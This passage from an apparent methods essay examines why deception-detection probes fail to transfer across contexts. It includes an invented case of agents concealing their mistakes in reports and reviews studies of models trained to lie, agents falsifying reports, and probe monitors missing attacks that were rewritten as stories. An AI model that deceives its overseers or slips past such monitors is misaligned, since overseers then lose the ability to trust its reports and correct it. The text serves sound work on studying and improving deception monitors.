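Sandhaeger and Siegel found many errors of the second kind in simulations of magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They gave the two contexts orthogonal codes in separate groups of brain sources. Even with the sources 50 mm apart, about 70% of simulated experiments found significant transfer, because each sensor picks up signals from many sources. The false-positive rate fell to the expected level in most conditions when they also required that transfer not be significantly below the ceiling. Language-model recordings don't mix signals in this way, but a cue present in both datasets can also produce transfer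 between separate codes.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that only one explanation applies, that the researcher has plenty of data, and that the same matrix M is used throughout.

| Explanation | AUROC of A's probe in B | Refitting intercept and scale | Ratio to the ceiling | Training on many contexts, testing on a new one | What should restore transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
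| Offset | As high as for B's own probe | Restores accuracy | About 1 | Good AUROC | A new threshold |
| Gain | As high as for B's own probe, which may be weak | Corrects the size of predictions | About 1 | As good as B's signal allows | A new scale, though a weak signal stays weak |
| Curvature | Any value | Little help | Below 1, possibly negative | Good if training covers the range and a linear probe can fit it | Matched ranges or a suitable curved map |
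| Noise | Above 0.5, perhaps barely | Little help | About 1 | Better if the training noise is varied | Weights recalculated for B's noise |
| Shortcut cue | Any value, below 0.5 if the cue reverses | Little help | Usually below 1, possibly negative | Better if the cue varies in training | Balanced cues in A |
| Label change | Any value, near 0 if the labels reverse | Little help, unless the sign reverses | Usually below 1, possibly negative | Poor if the new labels mean something else | Labels in B that follow A's definition |
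| Orthogonal codes | About 0.5 if the weights follow A's code | No help | About 0 | About 0.5 if no training context shares B's code | Only new weights from B |

Erasure can be used as a further check. Removing A's class difference should also make the variable unreadable in B if the two differ by an offset, a change of gain or a change of noise, but not if their codes are orthogonal.

### A hypothetical case

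Suppose a researcher trains a probe on lies that a model was told to tell about simple facts. The probe's AUROC on new examples of these lies is 0.98. The researcher then applies it to an agent's reports to users, some of which conceal the agent's mistakes. Its accuracy on these reports is 51%, so the researcher drafts the conclusion that lying and concealment have orthogonal representations. These numbers are invented.

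A probe trained on the reports can detect concealment in them, with an AUROC of 0.84. The logs show that in 20% of the reports labeled as concealing, the agent had not noticed its mistake. Removing those reports raises the AUROC of the probe trained on the reports to 0.92, and that of the original probe from 0.62 to 0.65. A new threshold raises the original probe's accuracy from 51% to 61%, compared with 84% for the probe trained on the reports.

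The researcher next notices that the instructed lies are shorter than the honest answers, while concealing reports are no shorter than honest ones. Balancing the lengths and retraining the probe raises the transferred AUROC to 0.71. Transfer in the other direction, from reports to instructed lies, gives 0.80, which is unsurprising because instructed lies are easier to detect. A probe trained on six other kinds of deception, but on no reports, scores 0.79 on the reports.

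The cross-validated distances are 9 for instructed lies and 4 for reports, so the ceiling is 6. The observed value is 2.4, which is 0.40 of the ceiling (95% interval 0.33 to 0.47). In simulations, this ratio falls between 0.95 and 1.05 with a shared code and between −0.08 and 0.08 with orthogonal codes. Steering along the direction for instructed lies reduces concealment from 40% to 34% of reports. Steering along the reports' own direction reduces it to 22%, while steering along random directions of the same length changes it by less than one percentage point.

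The researcher could now write:

> At the layer tested, the directions for instructed lying and for concealing mistakes partly overlap, and steering suggests that the model uses some of what they share. A misplaced threshold, wrong labels and a cue in the training data made the original accuracy of 51% exaggerate the difference between them. The probe is still too inaccurate to monitor agents' reports.

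### What evaluations of deception probes support

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a widely used deception probe, trained on statements preceded by instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive role-play responses with 1% false alarms. *Did you lie?* repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged whole responses by their average score. With the threshold set on whole responses, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The weights and the model's activity had not changed, so the threshold alone caused the drop of about 23 percentage points.

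*Did you lie?* then compared prompted lies with lies that models had learned to tell in training. For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at an AUROC of 0.75. A poor threshold may therefore account for about half of the drop in balanced accuracy.

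The study also tested models that were prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was near chance on these too, so training cannot be the only reason for its failure. A different probe, which reads the model's activity as it answers the question "did you lie?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version but only 0.65 across all the models trained to lie. The researchers had fitted the probes separately to each trained model, so moving probe weights between models cannot explain this drop. Training may have changed the code direction, but it may also have weakened the signal or left some models without a clear representation of their answers as lies. These results are good evidence against relying on either probe to detect trained lies, but they do not show that prompted and trained lies have separate representations.

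How strong the evidence must be depends on how the probe will be used. *Did you lie?* distinguishes a "weak hope", that detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. For the weak hope, a probe can be useful even if it detects something that only tends to accompany lying.

A monitor also has to work at a low false-alarm rate, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that it will. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, but only 18.9% with a rate of 1%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, that AUROC would imply a detection rate of about 71% at 1%, so a few harmless turns probably had unusually high scores. The agents were Gemini models,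 but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of their actions. The probe might therefore be a useful monitor, but it cannot show how Gemini represents deception.

Developers can sometimes repair a monitor without determining what the model represents. Kramár and colleagues used only short prompts to train a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens. It missed only 3.03% of attacks in long prompts, with false alarms on 1.23% of long coding prompts. Another type of probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks after training on short prompts and 1.34% after training on long ones as well, but the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. Neither repair made the probes reliable everywhere. For example, the windowed probe still missed 42.46% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories.

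In deployment there may be no labels to show that a probe has stopped working, and the probe's confidence is a poor indicator of failure. For the brain-scan probes in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, average confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with transfer to new datasets. The researchers predicted transfer better by clustering the unlabelled scans and checking whether the directions between clusters matched those in the training data. This measure had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with transfer. It could help to decide which new contexts to label first, but it is too weak to replace labelled tests.
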